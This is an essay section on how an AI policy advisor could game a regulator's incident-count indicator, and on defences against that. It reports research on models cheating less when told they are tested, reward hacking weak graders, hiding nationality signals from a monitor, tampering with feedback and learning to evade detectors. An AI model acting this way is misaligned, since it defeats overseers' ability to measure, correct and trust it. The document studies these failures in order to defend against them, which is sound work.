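In 2003 the government judged English emergency departments on how quickly they dealt with patients during one week, which it had announced in advance. Many hospitals brought in extra staff for that week. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood argued in the *British Medical Journal* the following year that more randomness would limit gaming but make the assessment less transparent. They compared a more random assessment to an unseen exam, for which students are safest studying the whole syllabus.

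Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who wanted to stop civil service candidates from knowing which part of the field their exam would cover. To study when it works, they model an employer who wants an agent to work on two tasks, where only the agent knows which one it finds easier. If the employer pays a known rate for each task, the agent can concentrate on the easier one.

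Offering the agent a choice between several known pay formulas doesn't solve this. To get an agent to work on both tasks, the employer must pay more for the task that agent finds harder. But a formula that does this for one type of agent is even more attractive to the other type, who finds that task easy and will do nothing else. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of such formulas gets both types to work on both tasks.

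One proposal is for the employer to announce two pay formulas, each favouring a different task, then choose one at random and keep the choice from the agent until the work is done. An agent that dislikes risk will then divide its effort between the tasks, so that its pay doesn't depend on one it has neglected.

For example, suppose an expert has ten hours and produces 12 units an hour on one task or 10 on the other. The employer tosses a coin to choose which task to pay for, and pays one dollar per unit. If the expert spends all ten hours on the easier task, they earn either $120 or nothing, which averages $60. If they divide the time equally, they earn $60 or $50, which averages $55. Someone who cares only about average earnings will work only on the easier task. But if the expert's satisfaction grows with the square root of the money they earn, their average satisfaction is 7.4 if they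 divide the time equally and 5.5 if they work only on the easier task.

The employer has to compensate the agent for the extra risk, so hidden weights aren't always worth using. Ederer and colleagues show that a known formula is better if the agent has no private information about the tasks, if the agent isn't risk-averse enough, or if balanced work matters too little to the employer. Hidden weights can be better when the agent only slightly prefers one task, or when it is strongly risk-averse and the measurements contain little random error. They also find that choosing the weights afterwards works much like drawing them at random.

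These arguments concern people and hospitals and don't transfer directly to a trained model. Reinforcement learning normally adjusts a model to raise its average score, so it would favour spending all ten hours on the easier task. A developer could train on the square root of the score instead, which would make the equal division more rewarding. But a public formula that adds the square roots of both measures would create the same incentive, so a developer that can measure both tasks doesn't need to hide anything to get this benefit.

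### How a hidden indicator leaks

Training a model on an indicator can teach the model about that indicator even if no instruction names it, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Training on every indicator in a rotation would likewise teach the model about all of them.

A model may also work out explicitly what earns the reward. OpenAI gives examples from training in which an internal model used its own behaviour to infer what had been rewarded. It also sometimes considered whether training might favour one forecast over another, which would be worrying in an advisor that forecasts the results of policies.

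Selection leaks information more slowly, but the leak can become large. Suppose a developer submits 400 sets of random answers to a hidden test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and sees only the total score for each set. About half of the sets will get slightly more than 500 right by luck. If the developer keeps those sets and answers each question by majority vote among them, the combined answers will get about 64% right. On new questions they would get 50%, because they reflect no knowledge.

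Two methods from 2015 slow this leak. In the *reusable holdout*, designed by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, a program compares a model's result on the training data with its result on the hidden data. If the two are close, it reports only the training result, which reveals almost nothing new. If they differ, it reports the hidden result with random noise added. The *Ladder*, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's method for leaderboards, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old one, so small lucky gains bring no feedback.

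A regulator could use the Ladder's rule and tell a developer about a new advisor's result only if it beats the current advisor's by more than chance would explain. But both methods were built for tests with many questions. With only four counts a year, the regulator would need a wide margin to rule out luck, so it would miss most real improvements.

A capable model can also guess the hidden indicators. For example, the obvious sources for measuring AI incidents are company reports, court cases, insurance claims and news stories, and most regulators have only a few such sources. AI systems can already recognise some tests. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model searching the web for answers recognised which benchmark it was taking.

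### Indicators used only for checking

The surest way to keep training from teaching an advisor to game an indicator is never to train on that indicator. A *held-out indicator* is one that the regulator uses only to check the advisor, never to reward, train or select it. It is meant to reveal gaming, but it doesn't reduce the incentive to game, because the advisor's score still comes from the main indicator.

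Suppose the regulator scores the advisor on company reports and keeps an audit as its held-out indicator. Option B lowers reports from 100 to about 62. If incidents had really fallen that much, auditors who found 100 incidents in last year's sample would find about 62 in a similar sample this year. Under option B they would find about 102. Such a count typically varies by about ten by chance, so the regulator could be confident that most of the fall in reports didn't reflect a fall in incidents.

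If an advisor fails the check and the regulator keeps asking the developer for new versions until one passes, the regulator is selecting on the held-out indicator. Suppose the check wrongly passes 10% of advisors that game the count. If a developer submits ten such advisors in turn, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

An indicator can't remain entirely held out, because no regulator would ignore a failed check. It can stay useful for longer if the regulator uses it rarely and reveals only whether the advisor passed. After a failure, the developer should look for the cause, such as training on report counts, instead of trying new versions until one passes. The regulator should then check the repaired advisor with a different indicator kept in reserve. This requires several good indicators on separate channels, which an agency that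 struggled to find one may not have.

### Can the advisor tell that it is being checked?

A held-out indicator also reveals little if the advisor recognises the check and behaves better during it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested this with a task designed to tempt AI agents to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

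| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

When told that somebody was measuring it, the newer model cheated about a fifth as often, while the older one hardly changed. The post calls these results "very tentative". They come from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice chose the sentence because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests. After a reader's comment, peralice also withdrew the original title, which had called the model paranoid.

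Other results in the post suggest that tests which look like tests can understate how often a model cheats. On peralice's own benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flaws in its scoring, and it sometimes misdescribed its solutions. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does.

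OpenAI, by contrast, found that six of its own models all handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks worse in safety tests than in real use (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the test's purpose incorrectly.

Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that a test was under way made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised success substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. This may be compatible with the result for Fable 5.2, because peralice's sentence also described what the benchmark measured. If so, hiding what a check measures matters more than hiding that checks take place.

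A regulator could use this by checking a random share of the advice and saying so in every request. The statement would be true and might improve the advice, though probably not where gaming looks legitimate, as in option B.

It is hard to say how much test recognition distorts current safety results. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states and found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic said little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether the change was for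 better or worse. Without that information, a regulator can treat the 43% as a reason for caution but can't use it to correct a test result.

The most practical response is to make checks resemble ordinary work. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* uses real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, to test a new model before release. A regulator could do the same with past requests for advice. It already knows how some of the old policies affected incidents and reporting, so it could compare the new advisor's recommendations with those results. It would have to leave out cases that the model's training data might cover.

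### Should a government use secret criteria?

Even if hidden indicators work, they face a democratic objection. Companies have to obey the regulator's policies and voters pay for them, so both can reasonably ask how the government will judge whether a policy succeeded. Secrecy also lets officials choose criteria that make them look good. Manheim accepts that public authorities face a higher burden than private firms to be fair and to prevent corruption.

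Random choice answers much of this objection, because the regulator can publish everything except the result of the draw. In January it could publish a list of five indicators, with exact definitions, and say that the winning numbers of a named public lottery will select one of them after the quarter ends. Nobody, including the regulator, would know the result in advance, and anyone could check it afterwards. Manheim suggests specifying the randomisation beforehand to remove worries about corruption. If the advisor gives advice throughout the quarter, the draw has to wait until the end, so the regulator can save money only on indicators it can still measure then.

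A public list helps an advisor that wants to game it. Protection then depends on how many separate channels the indicators come from and how hard it is to move them all, as in the model with n indicators. Accepting this risk for the sake of openness is reasonable if the list is good, but publishing five indicators that all come from one reporting channel would give the advisor a target without protecting anything.

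Held-out indicators are harder to justify because they have to stay secret until the regulator uses them. An independent audit office could keep the list and publish each indicator and its result after it is used, as exam boards release old papers. The public would still learn the criteria, though late, and officials couldn't quietly drop a check that embarrassed them.

The objection is also stronger against using a lottery to judge a policy than against using one to score an advisor. The regulator can evaluate the policy in public on every indicator it has, and use the lottery only for the advisor's score. But the two have to stay separate in practice. If officials use the published figures to choose next year's advisor, those figures become the real score, whichever indicators the lottery selects.

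## Defences that work when the indicator is known

A capable advisor may guess a hidden indicator, and a public authority may have to publish it. The regulator then needs defences that work even when the advisor knows what M is and how the agency measures it. Researchers have proposed several, mostly for AI agents that act for themselves. Their experiments didn't involve policy advice, so the effect of these defences on option B (a narrower definition and more paperwork) has to be worked out from the incentives.

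### Paying only for the right path

The most direct defence is to stop rewarding falls in the count that come from less reporting. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a training method that could do this. The paper calls part of an agent's surroundings *delicate* if it is hard to specify what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. The tastes of a content recommender's users are one example. The method scores each action by the result it would have had if the delicate part had developed as it would under a default action. The agent can still change the delicate part, but doing so does not improve its score.

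In the incident example, the delicate part is r, the share of incidents that companies report, and the default is to change nothing. The regulator therefore scores every policy as if companies still reported half of their incidents.

| Policy | True incidents | Actual count | Count with r held at 0.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: testing | 160 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| B: narrower definition, more paperwork | 205 | 61.5 | 102.5 | −2.5 |
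| C: testing, confidential reporting | 150 | 120 | 75 | 25 |

The ranking is now correct, but the advisor still has no reason to protect reporting. A policy that combined option C's testing with option B's paperwork might also reduce incidents to 150. It would then earn the same 25 points as option C, while leaving the regulator unaware of many incidents.

A small experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows this indifference. An agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate takes the long path. But if it sometimes acts at random and accidentally knocks the person into the river, it then takes the short path.

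Removing the incentive is enough only if side effects are unlikely to do harm. In a simulated recommender, removing it slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop the drift. The simulated users came to like whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their tastes.

The main drawback is that the regulator needs a causal model it can trust, including a good estimate of r. If it believed that option B had lowered r to 0.42 when the true value was 0.3, it would infer 146 incidents and score option B above option C. Auditors or capture–recapture could supply an estimate of r, but the regulator would also have to know that r is the only other path by which an option can affect the count. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that drawing the causal graph is hard in real settings. Experiments generally can't identify effects that unfold over several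 time steps, so the method relies on simulation or extra assumptions.

### Judging advice before its results arrive

A regulator without such a model could ask a competent person to rate each recommendation before anyone sees its effect on the count. This removes the direct reward for option B's low count. But if the agency is already carrying out a policy when people rate it, the policy can also change how they rate it.

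In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) address the incentive to tamper with ratings by separating the action an agent takes from the action its supervisor rates. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one, and is trained on the supervisor's rating of the other.

Suppose a judge would honestly give option A 6 points and option B 2, but carrying out option B inflates all the judge's ratings by 10 points, perhaps because the lower count makes the whole agency look successful. If the judge rates whichever option the agency carries out, option B gets 12 points and option A gets 6. With separate draws, the extra 10 points go to whichever recommendation the judge is rating, so option A keeps its four-point lead.

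The proof assumes that tampering raises every rating by the same amount, an assumption Uesato and colleagues think is too strong for many real settings. For example, after a year under the narrower definition, the judge might come to see narrow definitions as normal, which would raise option B's rating more than option A's.

The method was tested in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the agent's feedback, so the agent could raise its apparent score by moving the blocks.

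| Source of feedback | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval, and a smaller part came from the separate draw. A second algorithm showed the same pattern, tampering in 26% of episodes under ordinary approval and 12% with the separate draw. The approval was unrealistically good because it came from a network that had learned the task from the true rewards. An official judging AI policy has no such training.

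Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine approval with a limit on how far ahead training looks. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a model to raise the sum of its rewards over a whole task. MONA adjusts each action to raise only

immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of the action's later usefulness

An advisor could be trained using an official's estimate of how much harm its advice will prevent as its score. The official would make this estimate on the day the advisor gives the advice, without seeing what the advice leads to.

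MONA protects against plans that need several steps. In spring, an advisor could recommend that companies' own lawyers classify incidents, and in autumn it could recommend counting only those the lawyers call serious. Each proposal looks harmless by itself, but together they could cut the count sharply. Ordinary training over the whole year would reward the advisor for making both. Under MONA, the spring proposal earns credit only for benefits the official can foresee in spring.

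Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on two tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Its score depended on whether the program passed those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very easy tests. Its programs scored highly on these but badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but wrote better programs.

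In the other task, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on them. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

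The protection disappears if the approval depends on results. When the researchers based approval on how a frozen copy of the model finished the task, the hidden signals came back. They also warn against using a prediction market as the judge, because traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. A market on next quarter's incident count would rate option B highest, since traders would expect a count of about 62. An official who judged the new form by how a similar form changed the count at another agency would also rate option B highest.

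MONA also doesn't prevent gaming that takes a single step, and option B is a single recommendation. Its score depends entirely on whether the official recognises the gaming. Even competent people often disagree about such judgements, as the safety researchers in *TASTE* did.

Even if the judge is honest and careful, an advisor trained on approval has no reason to learn good strategies that the judge doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) shows how much the quality of approval matters. In its small grid world, an agent should push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera and be rewarded for two. In the original results, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of runs, while MONA with perfect approval led to none and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath replaced the perfect approval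 with a classifier trained on examples. The best version still produced no cheating, but only 11.9% of runs showed the intended behaviour. Heath attributes the failure to using far less training than the original experiment, so the result doesn't show that learned approval is useless.

### When the advisor persuades the judge

An advisor scored by a judge has a reason to learn what convinces the judge. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this in their analysis of MONA's incentives, which includes an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval.

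*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is a serious problem. Across 18,978 text conversations, AI systems and people tried to change participants' minds or get them to donate money. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved participants' agreement with a British policy by 8.3 percentage points on average. AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

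The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to messages of human length at human speed, the systems made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against an AI. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

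Most participants were not experts on the policies, and the AI systems had instructions to persuade them. An experienced official with a week to think would probably be harder to convince. But the AI systems still outperformed human persuaders by 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 points among those who knew less. The persuasive effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up after five to ten months.

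A regulator could therefore limit how much the advisor writes, or have its own staff describe each proposal to the judge in neutral terms. Shorter messages wouldn't solve the problem, since the restricted AI systems were still as persuasive as champion debaters. Staff summaries could leave out good arguments along with misleading ones. But a judge who never reads the advisor's case for option B can assess only the policy itself, and a plain description of longer forms and a narrower definition isn't very persuasive.

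### Detecting a false reading

The regulator could try to detect when the indicator has stopped tracking the outcome, instead of changing the score. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides four datasets for testing methods that do this. Each example describes some events and has several measurements of whether a desired outcome occurred. In a *trusted* set, the measurements are always right. In an *untrusted* set, they sometimes all indicate success when the outcome didn't occur, and the detector has to separate these false successes from real ones without labels showing which are which.

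| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond remains after some code runs | Three checks of the vault | Four methods clearly beat simple ones |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story really makes its target profit | What an auditor in the story would find | The best method helped but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three features of an edited version | The best method beat simple ones but fell well short |
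| Function correctness | A program works | Results of 5 to 10 tests | No method did much better than simple ones |

For the diamond dataset, the paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about whether the best methods performed nearly as well as a detector trained on the true answers.

The most successful method overall starts with a language model that has learned to predict the measurements. Researchers then train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to distinguish trusted examples from ones where the measurements disagree. Disagreement suggests a failed attempt at tampering, and researchers hope the probe will also detect successful attempts. The method is attractive for option B because a model that correctly predicts a count of 62 must somehow infer that companies will file fewer reports, and a probe might detect that inference.

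However, the regulator would need far more data than it has. The diamond dataset contains 5,000 trusted examples, while a quarterly count produces four readings a year. Roger and colleagues also used models that were small even for 2023, so their results are a poor guide to how well a probe would work on a current model.

Detectors look for inconsistencies, so they have trouble when all the measurements are wrong in the same way. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), a paper on sensors that count people in cities, found this with physical equipment. Detectors that checked only for statistical irregularities got much worse when the corrupted sensors agreed with each other, and worse still when the attacker knew how the detector worked. Under option B, company reports fall sharply while the auditors' estimate rises slightly, and this disagreement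 is easy to notice. If the auditors also adopt the narrower definition, much of it may vanish.

Penalising whatever a detector flags can also teach a model to evade the detector. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught every case of tampering by an agent it hadn't seen before. When they trained a new agent with a penalty for being caught, it learned to move the two blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes, slightly more than the agent with no detector. They suggest using a detector to decide whether to release a system, which would make it a kind of held-out indicator.

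### Training without feedback from consequences

A more radical proposal is to remove every training signal that depends on the effects of the advice. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, describe a system that the AI safety organisation LawZero is building. One component generates hypotheses and arguments, and another, the *estimator*, only gives probabilities. The estimator's training must satisfy *consequence invariance*, which means that each update must be the same regardless of what anyone might want its predictions to bring about. This rules out rewarding the estimator for the effects of its answers, including by ordinary reinforcement learning, and also rules out training it for anticipated future performance.

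The regulator would ask the estimator how likely each policy is to reduce true incidents. The estimator would gain nothing if the regulator adopted option B or if the reported count fell. Its training data would also help it distinguish the reported count (M) from the true number of incidents (Y), because LawZero rewrites claims to include their source. "There were 62 incidents" would become "companies reported 62 incidents", and the estimator would have to infer the true number.

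If consequence invariance works, it guarantees that training doesn't push the estimator towards preferred outcomes, but not that its answers are accurate. Even a perfectly neutral estimator will truthfully name option B if the regulator asks only which policy will produce the lowest count. The guarantee also applies only to training. A regulator that tries five estimators and keeps the one whose advice led to the lowest count has reintroduced feedback from consequences.

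Forecasts that change what they predict are the hardest case. An estimator that ignores its own influence will make errors, while one that accounts for it may have an incentive to choose self-fulfilling forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking, for many values of q, how likely the event would be if the estimator answered q, but they say that getting accurate answers to these questions is an open problem.

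Where several forecasts would each come true, LawZero's overview suggests choosing among them without regard to the consequences, such as by picking the least committal one. In the earlier bank-run example, the least committal of the three self-fulfilling forecasts is presumably 60%, which gives the bank a much worse chance than 10% would. Ignoring the consequences can therefore still lead to bad ones, and a person may have to choose instead. The overview contains no theorem or experimental results, so the proposal is best treated as a research plan for now.

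### Linking early scores to the eventual result

The defences so far either need an early measurement of r or do without the real outcome. *Recursive forecasting*, which Arun describes, keeps the real outcome in the score but also rewards the model before that outcome is known. It is meant for a model that tries only to score well soon after it answers. Such a model may forecast next month carefully but, when asked about next year, write something that only looks impressive.

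Arun's example is an election on 7 November. In August, the developer asks the model to predict what it will say in September about its October forecast. The table adds invented probabilities that one candidate will win, and gives each answer's score, which is its squared error.

| Date | What the model forecasts | Answer | Later compared with | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Its September answer | 60% | 55% | 0.0025 |
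| 7 September | Its October answer | 55% | 70% | 0.0225 |
| 7 October | The election | 70% | The candidate wins (100%) | 0.09 |

Every answer gets a score within about a month. Under squared error, the best August answer is the average of the answers the model might give in September. The best September answer is likewise the average of its possible October answers, and the best October answer is the candidate's chance of winning. The best August answer is therefore the model's August estimate of that chance. Without the last row, the model could score perfectly by giving the same arbitrary answer every month.

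Errors can build up along the chain. If the model adds 2 points to every forecast and predicts that it will keep doing so, its August answer will be 6 points too high. Arun expects training to correct this, since each step reveals part of the error.

The regulator could use the same method with yearly steps, asking how much harm AI systems will have done after four years if it adopts option B. The incident count would affect the score only as evidence that later forecasts could take into account. But an audit using the original definition would have to measure the harm at the end, and the regulator would learn the result only for the policy it chose.

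Arun points out several other limits. A forecast can bring about its own result. In one imagined case, AI developers ask whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules. The system predicts that they won't, so each developer speeds up and the prediction comes true. The model also has to believe that the developer will score its answers as described, or it may go back to writing answers that look good immediately. And if AI systems could influence the final measurement or take control of the rewards, the whole chain would lead to the wrong answer.

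Arun also warns that the forecasts become much less reliable if a developer trains another model to make them look good. Scoring an advisor by the recursive forecast for its own recommendation would train the advisor to do this. It would be safer to use the forecasts to inform the official who judges the advice.

### Limiting the pressure

The regulator can also reduce how much an advisor gains from an extreme result. Suppose it stops adding points once the count has fallen by 20. If counts always equalled their averages, options A and B would both earn 20 points, so option B would lose its advantage.

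Because real counts vary by chance, the cap only shrinks option B's lead, from 18.5 points to 3.6. With the Poisson variation assumed earlier, option A's count will be above 80 about half the time, so its average score is only about 16.4. Option B nearly always reaches the limit and averages almost exactly 20. The cap doesn't help option C, which still loses points because reports rise. It also stops rewarding the advisor for real improvement beyond the limit.

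*Quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, limits the search for a high score. In a simple version, the regulator asks for 50 proposals, ranks them by forecast count, and picks one at random from the ten lowest. If each proposal has a 0.8% chance of gaming the count, an average of 0.4 of the 50 will be gamed. Even if all the gamed proposals reach the top ten, the chance of picking one is at most 0.4 ÷ 10, or 4%. Always taking the lowest forecast could raise that chance to 33%. The drawback is that the regulator gets a typical good proposal instead of the best one. The method also protects less when gaming is common. At a rate of 4.1% per proposal, the upper limit on the chance of picking a gamed one rises to about 20%.

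An easier defence is to require the advisor to state how each proposal could move the indicator without improving the outcome. For option B, an honest advisor would state that companies will file fewer reports because the form is longer and the definition narrower. An official who might have missed this can then ask what happens to r.

The evidence that this would help is indirect. The simulated coffee trade showed that models can identify this kind of gaming, at least in simple cases. But they might not disclose it, because an advisor that loses points whenever an official rejects its proposal has a reason to leave the statement vague. Farquhar and colleagues also note that letting an agent explain its action before the overseer rates it can make single-step gaming more likely, so an advisor could use a required statement to persuade the official.

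The regulator can reduce both problems by asking for a number. "Companies will report 30% of incidents instead of 50%" leaves little room for rhetoric, and auditors can check it later. Dividing the forecast count by the forecast reporting rate also gives a forecast of the true total. A second model could write the statement so that the advisor doesn't have to argue against its own proposal. Zero-sum competition between the two forecasters could discourage both from distorting the figure. The regulator should probably keep these statements away from future advisors, because Vaid's agents sometimes cheated after reading rejected cheats, and a list of ways to lower the count could have the same effect.

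### Which defences fail together

Using several defences helps little if the same mistake defeats them all.

| What the regulator relies on | Defences | How option B could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| A sound measurement of incidents or reporting | Path-specific scores, tampering detection, recursive forecasting | The auditors adopt the narrower definition |
| A judge who sees through bad advice | Decoupled approval, MONA, written disclosure | The official finds the reasons convincing |
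| The right question | Consequence invariance | The agency asks about reports instead of incidents |

Caps and quantilization limit how much option B scores or how often the regulator picks it, without identifying it. They are left out of the table for that reason, but they can be combined with any of the defences in it.

Adding a disclosure rule to MONA gives the official more information, but both defences fail if the advisor is good at persuading that official. Adding an audit of r is more useful because it doesn't depend on what the official believes. Suppose officials wrongly approve 30% of gamed proposals and audits miss 20%. If the errors are independent, only 6% get past both. If the proposals that fool the officials also tend to fool the auditors, as many as 20% could.

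MONA works by keeping results out of the advisor's score, but path-specific scores and recursive forecasting depend on results, so an advisor trained on all three would lose MONA's protection. The choice depends on whether the regulator trusts its auditors or its judges more. With good auditors, it can score the advisor on results with r held fixed. If its auditors are weak but its judges are good, it should score the advice in advance and use the audits only as a held-out check.

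With MONA, the regulator can still use forecasts of results if a separate system makes them and the judge sees them before rating the advice. The forecasts must cover incidents and reporting, because a forecast of the count alone would lead the judge to favour option B. The regulator should also write down the original definition of an incident before it asks for any advice, and require the judge, the forecaster and the auditors to keep using it even if the agency later changes what it counts.
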